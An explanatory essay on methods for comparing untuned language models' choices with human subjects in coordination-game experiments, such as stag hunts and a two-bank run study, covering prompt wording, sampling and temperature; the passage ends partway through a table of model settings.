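# Testing untuned language models against human choices in laboratory coordination games

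## Coordination games, untuned models and behavioural priors

Social scientists increasingly use large language models, the text generators behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in place of human subjects. A researcher describes an experiment to the model, asks for a choice many times and treats the answers as an estimate of what people would do. Researchers usually defend such estimates by comparing them with the choices of real people in a laboratory. Coordination games make this a demanding test, because each player's best choice depends on what the others will do, and economic theory often does not settle what that will be.

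### The stag hunt

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching, or fitting in with, the others' choices. One example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Another is deciding whether to leave money in a shaky bank, where a depositor does better to stay if the others stay and to withdraw if they rush to withdraw.

The standard small example is the stag hunt. Two hunters choose separately what to hunt. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs below come from *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, where the two options are peace and war. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests current language models with the same payoffs. The first number in each cell is the payoff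 to the hunter choosing the row.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is the best available reply to the others'. To find the equilibria, take the other hunter's choice as given. If the other hunts stag, stag pays 4 and hare pays 3, so stag is better. If the other hunts hare, hare pays 2 and stag pays nothing, so hare is better. Both hunting stag is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare: in either case, a hunter who switches alone loses by it. (A third equilibrium exists in which both players randomise.)

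If both players hunt stag, each gets 4, and if both hunt hare, each gets 2, so game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant. Hare is safer because it always pays at least 2, whereas stag pays zero if the other player hunts hare. The better choice depends on the probability p that the other player hunts stag. Stag pays 4p on average and hare pays 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p, so stag has the higher average payoff only if p is above two thirds. A player with no idea what the other will do, who puts p at one half, expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare, which makes hare the risk-dominant choice.

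### Why theory leaves the outcome open

So the analysis yields two stable outcomes and no way of choosing between them. Assuming that the players are rational, and know each other to be, does not help. Crawford explains in *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction* that this assumption alone eliminates only choices that are never a best reply, and in the stag hunt each choice is the best reply if the other player makes the same one. The players still do not know each other's strategies, a problem Crawford calls strategic uncertainty.

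Theorists have proposed principles for choosing among equilibria. Thomas Schelling thought that rational players who were certain of each other's payoffs would most plausibly reach the better outcome, though he also thought a little nervousness about the other side could prevent it. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten offered risk dominance as an alternative criterion. A later approach, global games, gives each player a slightly noisy private signal about the state of the world, which often leaves a single equilibrium. But the prediction then depends on assumptions about who knows what. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, object that these assumptions are very hard to check in a modern bank run, where news travels through private networks and social media.

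Experiments have not shown that either payoff dominance or risk dominance reliably predicts what people choose. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier stag-hunt experiments with 970 subjects, then ran their own, in which people played sixteen stag hunts at once for fifteen rounds, with a new partner each round. Two stag hunters earned 90 points each, and two hare hunters earned 60 each. In one version, a lone stag hunter got 20 and the partner who chose hare got 65. In that version, 47% of subjects chose stag in the first round and 20% in the last. When other subjects played the same game on its own, more of them chose stag from the start, and the share rose with experience. In a version where stag was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, the share choosing stag rose above 90% in one session and fell below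 20% in another.

Dal Bó and his co-authors found that people choose stag more often when it remains worthwhile at lower levels of trust. But the same payoffs can lead different groups to different outcomes, and a theorist could not predict from the payoff table alone which outcome a group would reach. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) turned to experiments in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* because deduction often fails to give a unique solution. Schelling compared the attempt to proving by formal deduction that a joke is funny. Simulated subjects are attractive because they could make such experiments cheaper.

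### Three meanings of "untuned"

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The first teaches it to predict text and produces a base model. The second, called post-training, teaches it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. "Untuned" can mean three different things about the resulting model, and a reader who confuses them will misread the evidence.

Rajan and Ruaño call their model untuned because they took it as released and did not train it on data about bank runs. Here, a model is untuned if nobody has trained it further on records of human choices. Centaur is a tuned model, which Marcel Binz and colleagues produced in 2025 by training an existing language model on data from psychology experiments. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026) contrasts Centaur with simulation by prompting alone and attributes Centaur's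 gains to the training. An untuned model's original training text may still contain a great deal about human choices, since it includes published experiments.

Other writers use "untuned" only for base models, which have had no post-training. Almost every model that the public uses has had some, and this matters for simulating human behaviour, as the title of *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) indicates.

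Finally, "untuned" can mean that nobody adjusted the prompt to bring the answers closer to human data. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, optimise the prompt on one set of human data and check the result on a related set. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, give a small example of such tuning. They told models to care only about total payoff, only about equality or only about themselves, and looked for the mixture of these characters that best reproduced human choices in six games about dividing money. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 37% concerned with total payoff, 10% with equality and 53% with themselves. In a new set of two-stage games, the mixtures roughly halved the mean squared error (the average squared gap between model and human shares), from 0.182 for models given no character to 0.094.

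That exercise changed none of GPT-4o's parameters, so the model stayed untuned in Rajan and Ruaño's sense, but the human data still influenced its choices through the prompt. If a researcher chooses a prompt by looking at an experiment's results, the model's agreement with that experiment is weak evidence that it resembles human players.

### From one prompt to a distribution of choices

A zero-shot prompt contains only the task's rules, payoffs and options, and a request for an answer. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples of answers. Examples can steer a model, but the researcher must also decide which ones to include, in what order and in what words. Rajan and Ruaño prefer zero-shot prompts partly for this reason.

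A laboratory experiment with a hundred subjects gives the share who chose each option, but a single query to a model gives only one answer, so researchers send the same prompt many times. At each step in writing its answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidates. With the temperature well above zero, the same stag-hunt prompt can produce "stag" on one query and "hare" on the next. The model has no memory of earlier queries unless the researcher puts them in the prompt. If a hundred queries return 62 stags and 38 hares, the model's choice distribution is 62% to 38%, which the researcher can compare with the human distribution. Horton and colleagues ran each of their one-stage money-dividing games a hundred times per model,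 at a temperature of 1.

It is less clear what the 62% is a percentage of. Liang (2025) sets out three possibilities in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. The model might represent one typical person whose answers vary a little. Each answer might be a draw from the whole human population. Or the model might be a collection of characters, any of which the right prompt can call up. The sampling procedure is the same under all three, so we cannot use it to tell which is correct.

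A hundred draws from a model can't replace a hundred people, because further draws only estimate the model's own probabilities more exactly. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it was fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, varying the size of the increase and the political views they assigned to the model. In about half of the combinations, all hundred answers were identical, so the further draws added nothing.

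### What a behavioural prior is

A behavioural prior is a default assumption about how people will choose, which a researcher adopts before seeing data on the case and corrects or abandons when the data arrive. Rajan and Ruaño needed one because their simulated depositors had to decide whether to withdraw. They thought hand-written rules were too brittle, so they let a language model decide, and they describe the model as a prior that others can inspect and test.

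The term "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a belief that is updated on evidence by a fixed rule. Economists sometimes use theory in nearly this way. Liang describes a method by Fessler and Kasy (2019) that averages a theory's predictions with an estimate based only on the data, and gives the theory more weight the better it fits. The term is used more loosely for language models. Rajan and Ruaño claim only that an untuned model can capture the direction in which choices move when conditions such as risk change (what economists call comparative statics).

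An economist fits a model by picking a family of formulas, such as one with a single number for how much people dislike risk, and using observed choices to find the formula in that family with the smallest prediction errors. This guarantees some agreement with those choices. An untuned language model with a fixed prompt has not been adjusted to match the choices, so its agreement with an experiment is more informative, provided it is not reproducing a published result from memory.

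A behavioural prior is also weaker than a forecast, which predicts what will happen in a particular case, such as how many depositors will leave a particular bank next week. Rajan and Ruaño say they offer neither a calibrated forecast nor a theory of cognition. A model can produce the right share of stag choices even if nothing inside it resembles how people think when they make that choice.

These disclaimers lower the standard considerably, and I think reasonably, but they rely heavily on the promise of correction, because a prior that nobody checks against data is just an assumption.

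### From *homo silicus* to simulated populations

The economist John Horton made the best-known version of the proposal in 2023, in a first draft that used the now-retired model GPT-3. Economists have long reasoned about *homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues fixed goals rationally. Horton suggested also using *homo silicus*, a language model that researchers give money, information and preferences, then place in a situation to see what it does. He argued that these models have absorbed an enormous amount of text in which people reason about buying, bargaining and working, along with much of social science.

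The current version of the paper, from February 2026, presents the method as closer to economic theory than to evidence. Simulations can suggest hypotheses and help to plan experiments, but claims about people still need to be confirmed with human subjects. In the paper's own results, for example, models without an assigned character chose quite differently from the original human subjects in the money-dividing games, even though that experiment was almost certainly in their training text.

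Researchers have also used language models to simulate people in settings well beyond such small games. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with "generative agents", language-model characters that remember, plan and talk to one another. *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (2026) applies the idea to transport research, but notes that the field still lacks systematic procedures for designing prompts and producing data fit for statistical analysis. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew short player profiles from earlier experiments and tested them on 616 public-goods games, 144 bargaining games and 1,480 variants of a money-request game. Their best profiles, each containing a single behavioural feature, predicted human outcomes better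 than the baseline, an untuned model with no profile.

The first question for anyone who wants to use that baseline for a coordination game is how close its choices come to people's. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 that compare models with human subjects in strategic games. All of them report some measurable divergence, and one found that models did well in games of self-interest but poorly in games that required coordination. The size of the gap can rarely be worked out from the published papers, so claims of closeness often rest on someone's judgement of a chart.

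Liang worries that even if a language model's choices closely match people's in one game, nothing guarantees that they will in a new one, whereas a theory's predictions for both games follow from the same logic. The problem can arise even when the game stays the same. In the stag hunt, a model that chose stag in 47 of 100 draws would almost exactly match the first round of Dal Bó and his co-authors' sixteen-game sessions, but would underestimate how often people chose stag when they played that game on its own.

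## Choosing the human experiment to test against

Whether a model seems to resemble people can depend on which human experiment the researcher compares it with. A researcher who tries enough experiments will find one that the model matches, so it is better to choose the experiment before running the model, and for reasons unrelated to the model's answers.

The experiment needs published instructions, because the prompt should tell the model only what the subjects knew. Details of wording can matter. Dal Bó and colleagues ran stag hunts in which subjects chose between options called 1 and 2, so a prompt about stags and hares would add associations that those subjects never had.

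The data also need to include individuals' first-round choices, made before they learned anything about the other players, because a single query to a model corresponds to a first choice. A tenth-round choice depends on the nine rounds before it, and a session average mixes players' first choices with those they made after gaining experience.

An experiment with only one treatment, meaning one version of the game, is too easy to match by accident. A model that chooses stag 60% of the time whatever the payoffs will match any experiment in which 60% of people chose stag, and only a second treatment with different payoffs can reveal that it ignores the payoffs. A larger sample also gives a more precise estimate of how people choose. If half of all people would choose stag, the share in a sample of 20 can easily fall anywhere between 30% and 70%, while the share in a sample of 190 will usually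 fall between 43% and 57%. A less famous experiment is also better, since a model may reproduce a well-known result from its training text.

### What people do in stag hunts and minimum-effort games

The sixteen stag hunts of Dal Bó and colleagues do well on the number of treatments. The payoffs differ only in what a lone stag hunter gets and what a hare hunter gets when the partner hunts stag. Together these determine the basin of attraction of stag, which is the highest probability of the partner choosing hare at which stag still pays. In the stag hunt set out earlier, the basin is one third. Stag is risk-dominant when the basin is larger than one half. Four of the sixteen games show the pattern, with 70 subjects playing each:

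| Lone stag hunter gets | Hare hunter gets if partner hunts stag | Basin of stag | Chose stag, round 1 | Chose stag, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 20 | 65 | 0.38 | 47% | 20% |
| 30 | 45 | 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 40 | 25 | 0.76 | 84% | 97% |

People respond moderately to the payoffs at first and much more strongly with experience. Across all sixteen games, the share choosing stag ranged from 39% to 84% in the first round and from 9% to 97% in the last. If a model gave 97% for the final game in the table, that would match the last round but be far too high for the first.

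The size of the basin helps predict whether stag choices will rise or fall from one treatment to another, but it doesn't reliably predict the share of people who choose stag. In the eight earlier experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, most treatments had a basin between 0.2 and one third. After eight rounds, the share choosing stag in treatments with basins between 0.1 and 0.5 still varied from 0% to 90%. Some of this variation seems to come from how often the same two people could expect to meet. People chose differently when they played a single game, so a researcher using the sixteen-game data would have to show the model all sixteen at once.

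The minimum-effort game extends the stag hunt to more players and more options. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students choose an effort from 1 to 7. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 earned only 10 cents if anyone else chose 1. Every outcome in which all choose the same effort is an equilibrium, and everyone prefers the equilibria with higher effort.

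*Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri, 2008) reports that first choices were widely spread, with 5 the most common. Efforts then fell, and *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 72% of subjects reached the lowest effort within ten rounds. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7 straight away and 96% had reached it by the fifth round, so the students evidently understood the game. Group size also mattered. Among students paired with a fixed partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, while pairs that changed every round showed no clear trend.

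These data are good for testing a language model because seven options show more about the spread of choices than two do, and because no simple theory reproduces the first choices. Costa-Gomes and colleagues fitted several models of strategic thinking to those choices. The best fit came from assuming that everyone aims for 7 and sometimes errs, which captured about 60% of the possible improvement in fit over random choice.

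However, the same students played several treatments in sequence, so only the first treatment gives true first choices. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some signs that the order of treatments affected later choices. Hundreds of papers also cite the experiment, so its results probably appear many times in any large model's training text.

### The two-bank experiment

Rajan and Ruaño checked their simulated depositors against a less famous experiment. For *Bank choice, bank runs, and coordination in the presence of two banks* (2023), Arifovic, de Jong and Kopányi-Peuker recruited 574 people, mostly students, at universities in Amsterdam and Vancouver. The subjects played online in 48 sessions, usually of twelve people, between May and October 2021. The study appeared in a journal in 2024, and the 2023 version includes the full instructions.

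Each session lasted 50 rounds. Each round, every subject received 75 points and deposited them in either the Round Bank or the Square Bank. The subject then decided whether to withdraw immediately or wait for interest, without knowing how many others had chosen the same bank or what they were doing. The Round Bank paid more if everyone waited, but fewer withdrawals could make it fail. A subject's payoff depended only on the decisions of people in the same bank.

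Let f be the fraction of a bank's depositors who withdraw. The bank invests all its deposits. Each point invested grows to R points if the bank holds the investment to the end, but fetches only L points, less than one, if the bank sells early. The payoffs are:

- withdraw: 75L / f or 75, whichever is smaller
- wait: 75R(1 − f/L) / (1 − f) or 0, whichever is larger

To pay the withdrawers in full, the bank must sell a fraction f/L of its investments. The remaining fraction, 1 − f/L, grows by the factor R, and the depositors who waited, a fraction 1 − f of all depositors, share it equally. Once f reaches L, the bank has sold everything, so those who waited get nothing. If f exceeds L, the withdrawers split the proceeds and receive less than 75 each.

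In the low-risk Round Bank, R is 2.67 and L is 0.2. If nobody withdraws, everyone gets 200. If one of the five depositors withdraws, that person gets 75 and the other four get nothing. If two withdraw, they get about 38 each.

Waiting and withdrawing pay the same at one value of f, called f\*. While the bank can still pay withdrawers in full, withdrawing yields 75, so the condition is R(1 − f/L) = 1 − f. Solving for f gives

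f\* = L(R − 1) / (R − L).

Below f\*, waiting pays more, and above it withdrawing does. A low f\* therefore means a fragile bank. Arifovic and colleagues combined four types of bank into three risk levels:

| Risk level | Bank | R | L | Payoff if all wait | f\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Round | 2.67 | 0.20 | 200 | 0.135 |
| Low | Square | 1.67 | 0.80 | 125 | 0.615 |
| Medium | Round | 2.67 | 0.20 | 200 | 0.135 |
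| Medium | Square | 2.33 | 0.40 | 175 | 0.276 |
| High | Round | 3.00 | 0.10 | 225 | 0.069 |
| High | Square | 2.67 | 0.20 | 200 | 0.135 |

For the high-risk Round Bank, Arifovic and colleagues report an f\* of 0.103, but their formulas give 0.069. The reported figure can't be right, because at 0.103 the bank has already sold everything and waiting pays nothing.

With all twelve subjects in one bank, eight have to withdraw from the low-risk Square Bank before those who waited do worse than those who left. The number is four in the medium-risk Square Bank, two in the low-risk Round Bank, and one in the high-risk Round Bank.

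The table also shows that "risk" describes the two banks together. Moving from low to medium risk leaves the Round Bank unchanged but makes the Square Bank more fragile and raises its payoff. High risk changes both banks. A model could correctly predict which way human choices shift for only one of these changes.

Subjects saw graphs of the payoffs, not the formulas, and had to answer five questions correctly before they could start. They had a minute for each decision. After each round, subjects in half of the groups learned only what fraction had withdrawn from their own bank, while those in the other half saw the numbers of depositors and withdrawals at both banks. This difference in feedback could hardly affect first-round choices, which came before any feedback, so the first-round data from both halves can be pooled.

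### One equilibrium with a coordination problem inside it

The game as a whole has only one equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomising. In it, everyone deposits in the Round Bank and waits, and nobody can gain by switching alone. If all twelve subjects wait in the Square Bank under low risk, each earns 125 points, but a subject who moved alone to the Round Bank and waited would earn 200. If all twelve deposit in the Round Bank and withdraw, each gets 15 points, but any one of them could have earned 125 by depositing alone in the Square Bank and waiting.

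The coordination problem is in the second decision. Once twelve people have deposited in the Round Bank, they can no longer switch to the other bank. If the other eleven wait, waiting pays 200 and withdrawing pays 75. If the other eleven withdraw, waiting pays nothing and withdrawing pays 15. So it is stable for everyone to wait or for everyone to withdraw, as in a stag hunt. Subjects had to make this decision without knowing what the others had done. Although the whole game has a single equilibrium, they could not tell from this how many people had worked it out.

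This structure makes the experiment a better test of whether a model resembles people than a game that theory can't solve. A model that solves the game will wait in the Round Bank every time, which would make it a poor substitute for the students. In an earlier one-shot experiment with fifteen pairs of banks, de Jong found that only about half of the subjects waited there, and that most of the rest deposited in the safer bank.

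### Working out the first-round shares

Arifovic and colleagues chart the first-round choices and report a regression from which readers can calculate each option's share at each risk level. The reference option is waiting in the Round Bank. For each of the other three options, the regression estimates the natural logarithm of the ratio of that option's share to the reference option's share.

Under low risk, the estimates are −0.069 for waiting in the Square Bank, −1.935 for withdrawing from the Square Bank and −3.807 for withdrawing from the Round Bank. Raising e to each estimate gives 0.933, 0.144 and 0.022. These are ratios to the reference option, waiting in the Round Bank, so for every 1,000 people who waited in the Round Bank, about 933 waited in the Square Bank. With 1 for the reference option, the four ratios add up to 2.100. Dividing each by this total gives shares of 47.6% for the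 reference option and 44.4%, 6.9% and 1.1% for the other three, in the order above.

The regression adjusts each logarithm for the other risk levels. The adjustments are −0.016, 0.371 and 1.300 under medium risk, in the same order, and −0.091, 0.974 and 1.715 under high risk. The high-risk logarithms are therefore −0.160, −0.961 and −2.092. These give ratios of 0.852, 0.382 and 0.123, which total 2.358 with the reference included.

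Because the number of people making each choice must be a whole number, the shares also show how many subjects are behind each one. The counts below reproduce the regression's coefficients and its reported log likelihood (a measure of fit) of −607.415.

| Risk level | Round, wait | Square, wait | Square, withdraw | Round, withdraw | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 (48%) | 84 (44%) | 13 (7%) | 2 (1%) | 189 |
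| Medium | 86 (45%) | 79 (42%) | 18 (9%) | 7 (4%) | 190 |
| High | 81 (42%) | 69 (36%) | 31 (16%) | 10 (5%) | 191 |

Summing the two withdrawal columns gives the share who withdrew, which was 8% under low risk, 13% under medium risk and 21% under high risk. The share who deposited in the Round Bank barely changed, at 49%, 49% and 48%. So when the banks became more fragile, more people withdrew, but people divided between the banks as before instead of moving to the safer one.

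Subjects withdrew mainly from the Square Bank. Under high risk, 31% of its depositors withdrew, compared with 11% at the Round Bank. Arifovic and colleagues suggest that people who plan to withdraw have little reason to choose the Round Bank, which is worse for withdrawing, so those who do choose it mostly intend to wait. A model that withdrew more from the Round Bank, the one labelled risky, would seem sensible but would not behave like these subjects.

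Of the differences between risk levels, only the one between low and high risk is firm enough to count heavily against a model that gets it wrong. In the regression, high risk significantly raised both kinds of withdrawal relative to waiting in the Round Bank, whereas medium risk had no significant effect on either. When the researchers compared treatments in pairs, separately for each feedback condition, they found no significant differences. However, those comparisons had only about 95 subjects on each side, and the test has little power when there are only a few options.

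The results also differed between the two cities. By the same calculation, 53% of students in Amsterdam waited in the Round Bank under low risk, compared with 43% in Vancouver. Withdrawals rose between low and high risk in both cities, from 9% to 19% in Amsterdam and from 6% to 24% in Vancouver. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size, and it would be unreasonable to expect a model to come within two or three points of a human share that varies this much between two universities.

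### Independent choices and shared histories

In the first round, no subject has seen anyone else's choice, so the 570 choices are independent observations, about 190 for each risk level.

That ends with the first feedback, because from the second round on, twelve people are reacting to a history they made together. Arifovic and colleagues found that the more depositors withdrew from a subject's bank in one round, the less likely that subject was to wait in the Round Bank in the next. A few early withdrawals can therefore push a whole group away from waiting there. The regression for the full experiment covers 27,792 choices, but they come from 48 groups, 16 at each risk level, so the researchers calculated its standard errors by session.

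With 190 independent choices, the standard error on a share of 50% is 3.6 percentage points. If every group had settled on a single choice, each group would in effect supply one observation, and the standard error with 16 groups would be 12.5 points. Real groups fall somewhere in between. The problem is worse in the minimum-effort game, whose main treatment had 107 subjects but only seven groups. A researcher who compared a model with the tenth-round choices as if they were 107 independent observations would greatly overstate the evidence.

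First rounds are therefore the best data for a statistical comparison, but they leave out learning, which changed the results a great deal. Arifovic and colleagues counted a group as having converged if at least 90% of its members chose the same strategy for two rounds in a row and the group then kept this up in at least three quarters of the remaining rounds. By this measure, 8 of the 16 low-risk groups and 9 of the 16 medium-risk groups converged, mostly on waiting in the Round Bank. None of the high-risk groups did, even after 50 rounds. The first-round shares differ by only a few points in most columns, too little to predict this divide.

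Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, notes that the treatments run by van Huyck and his co-authors began with roughly similar choices and then diverged strikingly. When payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest, nearly every group converged on its own first-round median, so an error in a model's first choices would persist to the last round. In the minimum-effort game with large groups, efforts fell to the lowest level wherever they had started, so a model could get the first round wrong and still get the last round right.

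Another reason to study first choices in bank-run experiments is that few people live through more than one or two runs. Some experimenters have studied only first-round or one-off decisions for that reason. Arifovic and colleagues accept the point but think learning still matters, because people face other kinds of coordination problems all the time and may apply what they learned there to a bank run. If so, even a subject's first choice in the laboratory partly reflects experience that the experimenter can't observe and a researcher can't copy into a prompt.

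## Turning the experiment into a prompt and a sample of choices

Before making their first choice in the two-bank experiment, subjects read several pages of instructions, studied two graphs and passed a quiz. A researcher who wants a language model to make the same choice must decide how to turn all this into a prompt and how to sample the answers. Both decisions can change the result considerably.

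### Instructions, payoffs and the quiz

The obvious starting point is the original instructions. Arifovic and colleagues changed only the graphs and a few numbers between risk levels, so a researcher who copies their text can attribute any shift in the model's choices to the payoffs. But the text also covers Zoom, time limits and payment details, and a model may have seen it in training. A paraphrase is shorter and less likely to match training text, but it makes it easier for the researcher to slant the task.

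Wording can affect a model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 versions of each of seven economic tasks, changing the story and style but not the payoffs. They used some of the versions to fit a simple formula that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs. They then compared its predictions for a held-out version with those of a formula fitted directly to that version. They measured the difference with a form of total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance averaged 0.35 across four models. It was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, about 0.20 for two-player games with a payoff table (some of them coordination games) and just over 0.5 for a trust game.

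Some rewordings make little difference. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a game about contributing to a common pot as a community project. The model Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94.0% of its tokens, compared with 93.5% under the original wording, although the 94.0% comes from a single run. A sensible compromise is to use the original text for the main test and a few paraphrases, written in advance, to check how much the result depends on the wording.

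The graphs are harder to copy. A model given the formulas behind them could calculate more exactly than a student could. A table of payoffs at several withdrawal rates is a closer substitute, but the choice of rates matters. In the low-risk Round Bank, waiting earns 111 points if 10% withdraw, but nothing if 20% do. Without the 10% entry, the table would not show that the bank can survive any withdrawals.

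The researcher can use the quiz to check that the model has understood the game. One question is what a subject earns by waiting in the Square Bank when a fifth of its depositors withdraw. The answer is 117 points under low risk, 109 under medium risk and 0 under high risk. Such questions are best put in separate queries, so that the answers can't influence the model's choices. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, found in early trials that models miscalculated the payoffs of a simple game, so they wrote every payoff into the prompt. They add that the human study they were copying does not report whether its subjects had understood the payoffs.

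### Option names, order and incentives

Models can favour an option because of its label. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes a study by Oh and Demberg in which many of the models' apparent moral preferences reversed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that when games were rerun with the letters A and B swapped, and with Z and Y instead, the models preferred particular letters rather than whichever option came first.

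The order of the options can also matter. In a game from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), two players had to pick the same option without communicating, and models succeeded 85% of the time. Shuffling the options lowered their success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, and by 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* guards against both problems by drawing one of six pairs of neutral letters for each trial and shuffling the order in every round. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a stag hunt in which stag is always called A and listed first, so a bias toward A would look like a willingness to cooperate. Its authors acknowledge that they did not test for this bias.

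There is a case for keeping the original bank names in the two-bank game. Arifovic and colleagues always called the more fragile bank Round, so the human data already reflect any preference people have for that name. The researcher can shuffle the order of the answers in the main test and swap the names in a separate one.

Each query should also start a fresh conversation. Polachek and colleagues repeated a study in which 162 Japanese students played prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The students cooperated less as the stakes rose. The researchers had 400 simulated subjects per model play for 100, 200 and 400 yen in one conversation, in varying order. All three models cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, whatever the stakes. Across all orders, Gemini 1.0 Pro's cooperation rose with the stakes, from 57%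 to 65%.

A second wording of the same game, which called the options Strategy A and Strategy B, cut GPT-3.5's cooperation at the highest stake from 64% to 47%. GPT-4's cooperation fell from 7–9% to zero. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures don't show how current models would behave, but testing a second wording is still an easy precaution.

A prompt can describe the subjects' payment, but it can't reproduce their incentives because the model will never be paid. Students in Amsterdam earned one euro for every 675 points, so a payoff of 200 points was worth about 30 cents. Some researchers ask the model to predict what a participant would do, which avoids pretending that the model will be paid but produces a forecast instead of a choice. Others assign the model a character, as Polachek and colleagues did when they told their models to imagine being a Japanese student.

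### A prompt for the two-bank game

The following zero-shot prompt is for the low-risk treatment. The phrases in bold would give the answer away, and a researcher should delete them.

> You are taking part in a study of economic decisions with 11 other people. Everyone has the same information and faces the same choices. The more points you earn, the more money you will receive.
>
> This is the first of 50 rounds. You have 75 points to deposit in Round Bank **(the risky bank)** or Square Bank **(the safe bank)**. Round Bank can pay more interest but is more vulnerable to early withdrawals. After choosing a bank, you either withdraw at once or wait for interest. You must decide without knowing how many others chose your bank or what they are doing. Your points depend on your decision and on the share of your bank's depositors who withdraw:
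>
> | Share withdrawing | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
> |---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
> | Round, withdraw | – | 75 | 75 | 38 | 25 | 19 | 15 |
> | Round, wait | 200 | 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
> | Square, withdraw | – | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 60 |
> | Square, wait | 125 | 122 | 117 | 104 | 78 | 0 | – |
>
> **If everyone waits in Round Bank, nobody can gain by switching. About half of earlier participants waited there. You are more likely to withdraw if your bank is fragile.**
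>
> Reply with one of these answers and nothing else: Round, wait; Round, withdraw; Square, wait; Square, withdraw.

"Risky" and "safe" are the experimenters' labels, which the subjects never saw. The first bold sentence at the end reveals the equilibrium, and the second reveals the human result. The third is the most damaging for testing whether withdrawals rise with risk, because a model that merely follows it will produce that rise.

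Rajan and Ruaño report that the prompt for their laboratory check contained no human frequencies and no mention of equilibria, but they do not print it. They print the prompt for their bank-run simulation, which tells the simulated depositors that they are more likely to withdraw if the bank's probability of default is high or rising, if their neighbours are worried, or if many people withdrew in the last round. Depositors who withdraw under stress may therefore be following instructions. The laboratory check used a different prompt, so it can't validate the one used in the simulation.

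### Reasoning, temperature and model version

A model can answer at once or write out its reasoning first. Reasoning makes it less likely to misread the payoffs. When Dong and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, their measure of sensitivity to wording fell by 80% in games with a payoff table. It rose by 21% in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split money and the other can reject the offer. Reasoning can also make a model more rational than people. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, chose an action consistent with a Nash equilibrium in 99.5% of the payoff-table games, compared with 64% to 85% for the other models when they answered directly. In the two-bank experiment, more than half of the subjects did not choose the equilibrium strategy in the first round.

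The students' one-minute limit for each decision does not settle how long a model should reason, so it makes sense to run both versions. If the model must also explain its decision, the order matters. Rajan and Ruaño's simulation prompt puts the decision before the explanation, so the explanation cannot affect the decision.

At a temperature of T, the software raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 is the easiest to defend because it leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Rajan and Ruaño used 0.7. Suppose that a model's own probabilities exactly matched the human shares under low risk, where 8% of subjects withdrew. If the model picked its answer in a single draw at 0.7, only 3.4% of its answers would be withdrawals, so it would wrongly appear not to match the human subjects.

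Developers often update a model without changing its name, so a researcher needs to record the dated version. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, lists dated versions, such as the 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while Rajan and Ruaño give only the name gpt-4.1-mini. For several reasoning models, Cummins varied a "reasoning effort" setting instead of the temperature.

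### A factorial test of the settings

Most studies vary one or two such settings. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, varied five at once in a single family of models, Qwen 2.5:

| Setting | Versions |
|---|---|
| Size | six, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters |
| Temperature | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 |
| Quantisation (storing parameters less precisely to save memory) | four-bit, eight-bit |
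| Training | base model, post-trained model |
| Wording | neutral, cooperative, competitive |

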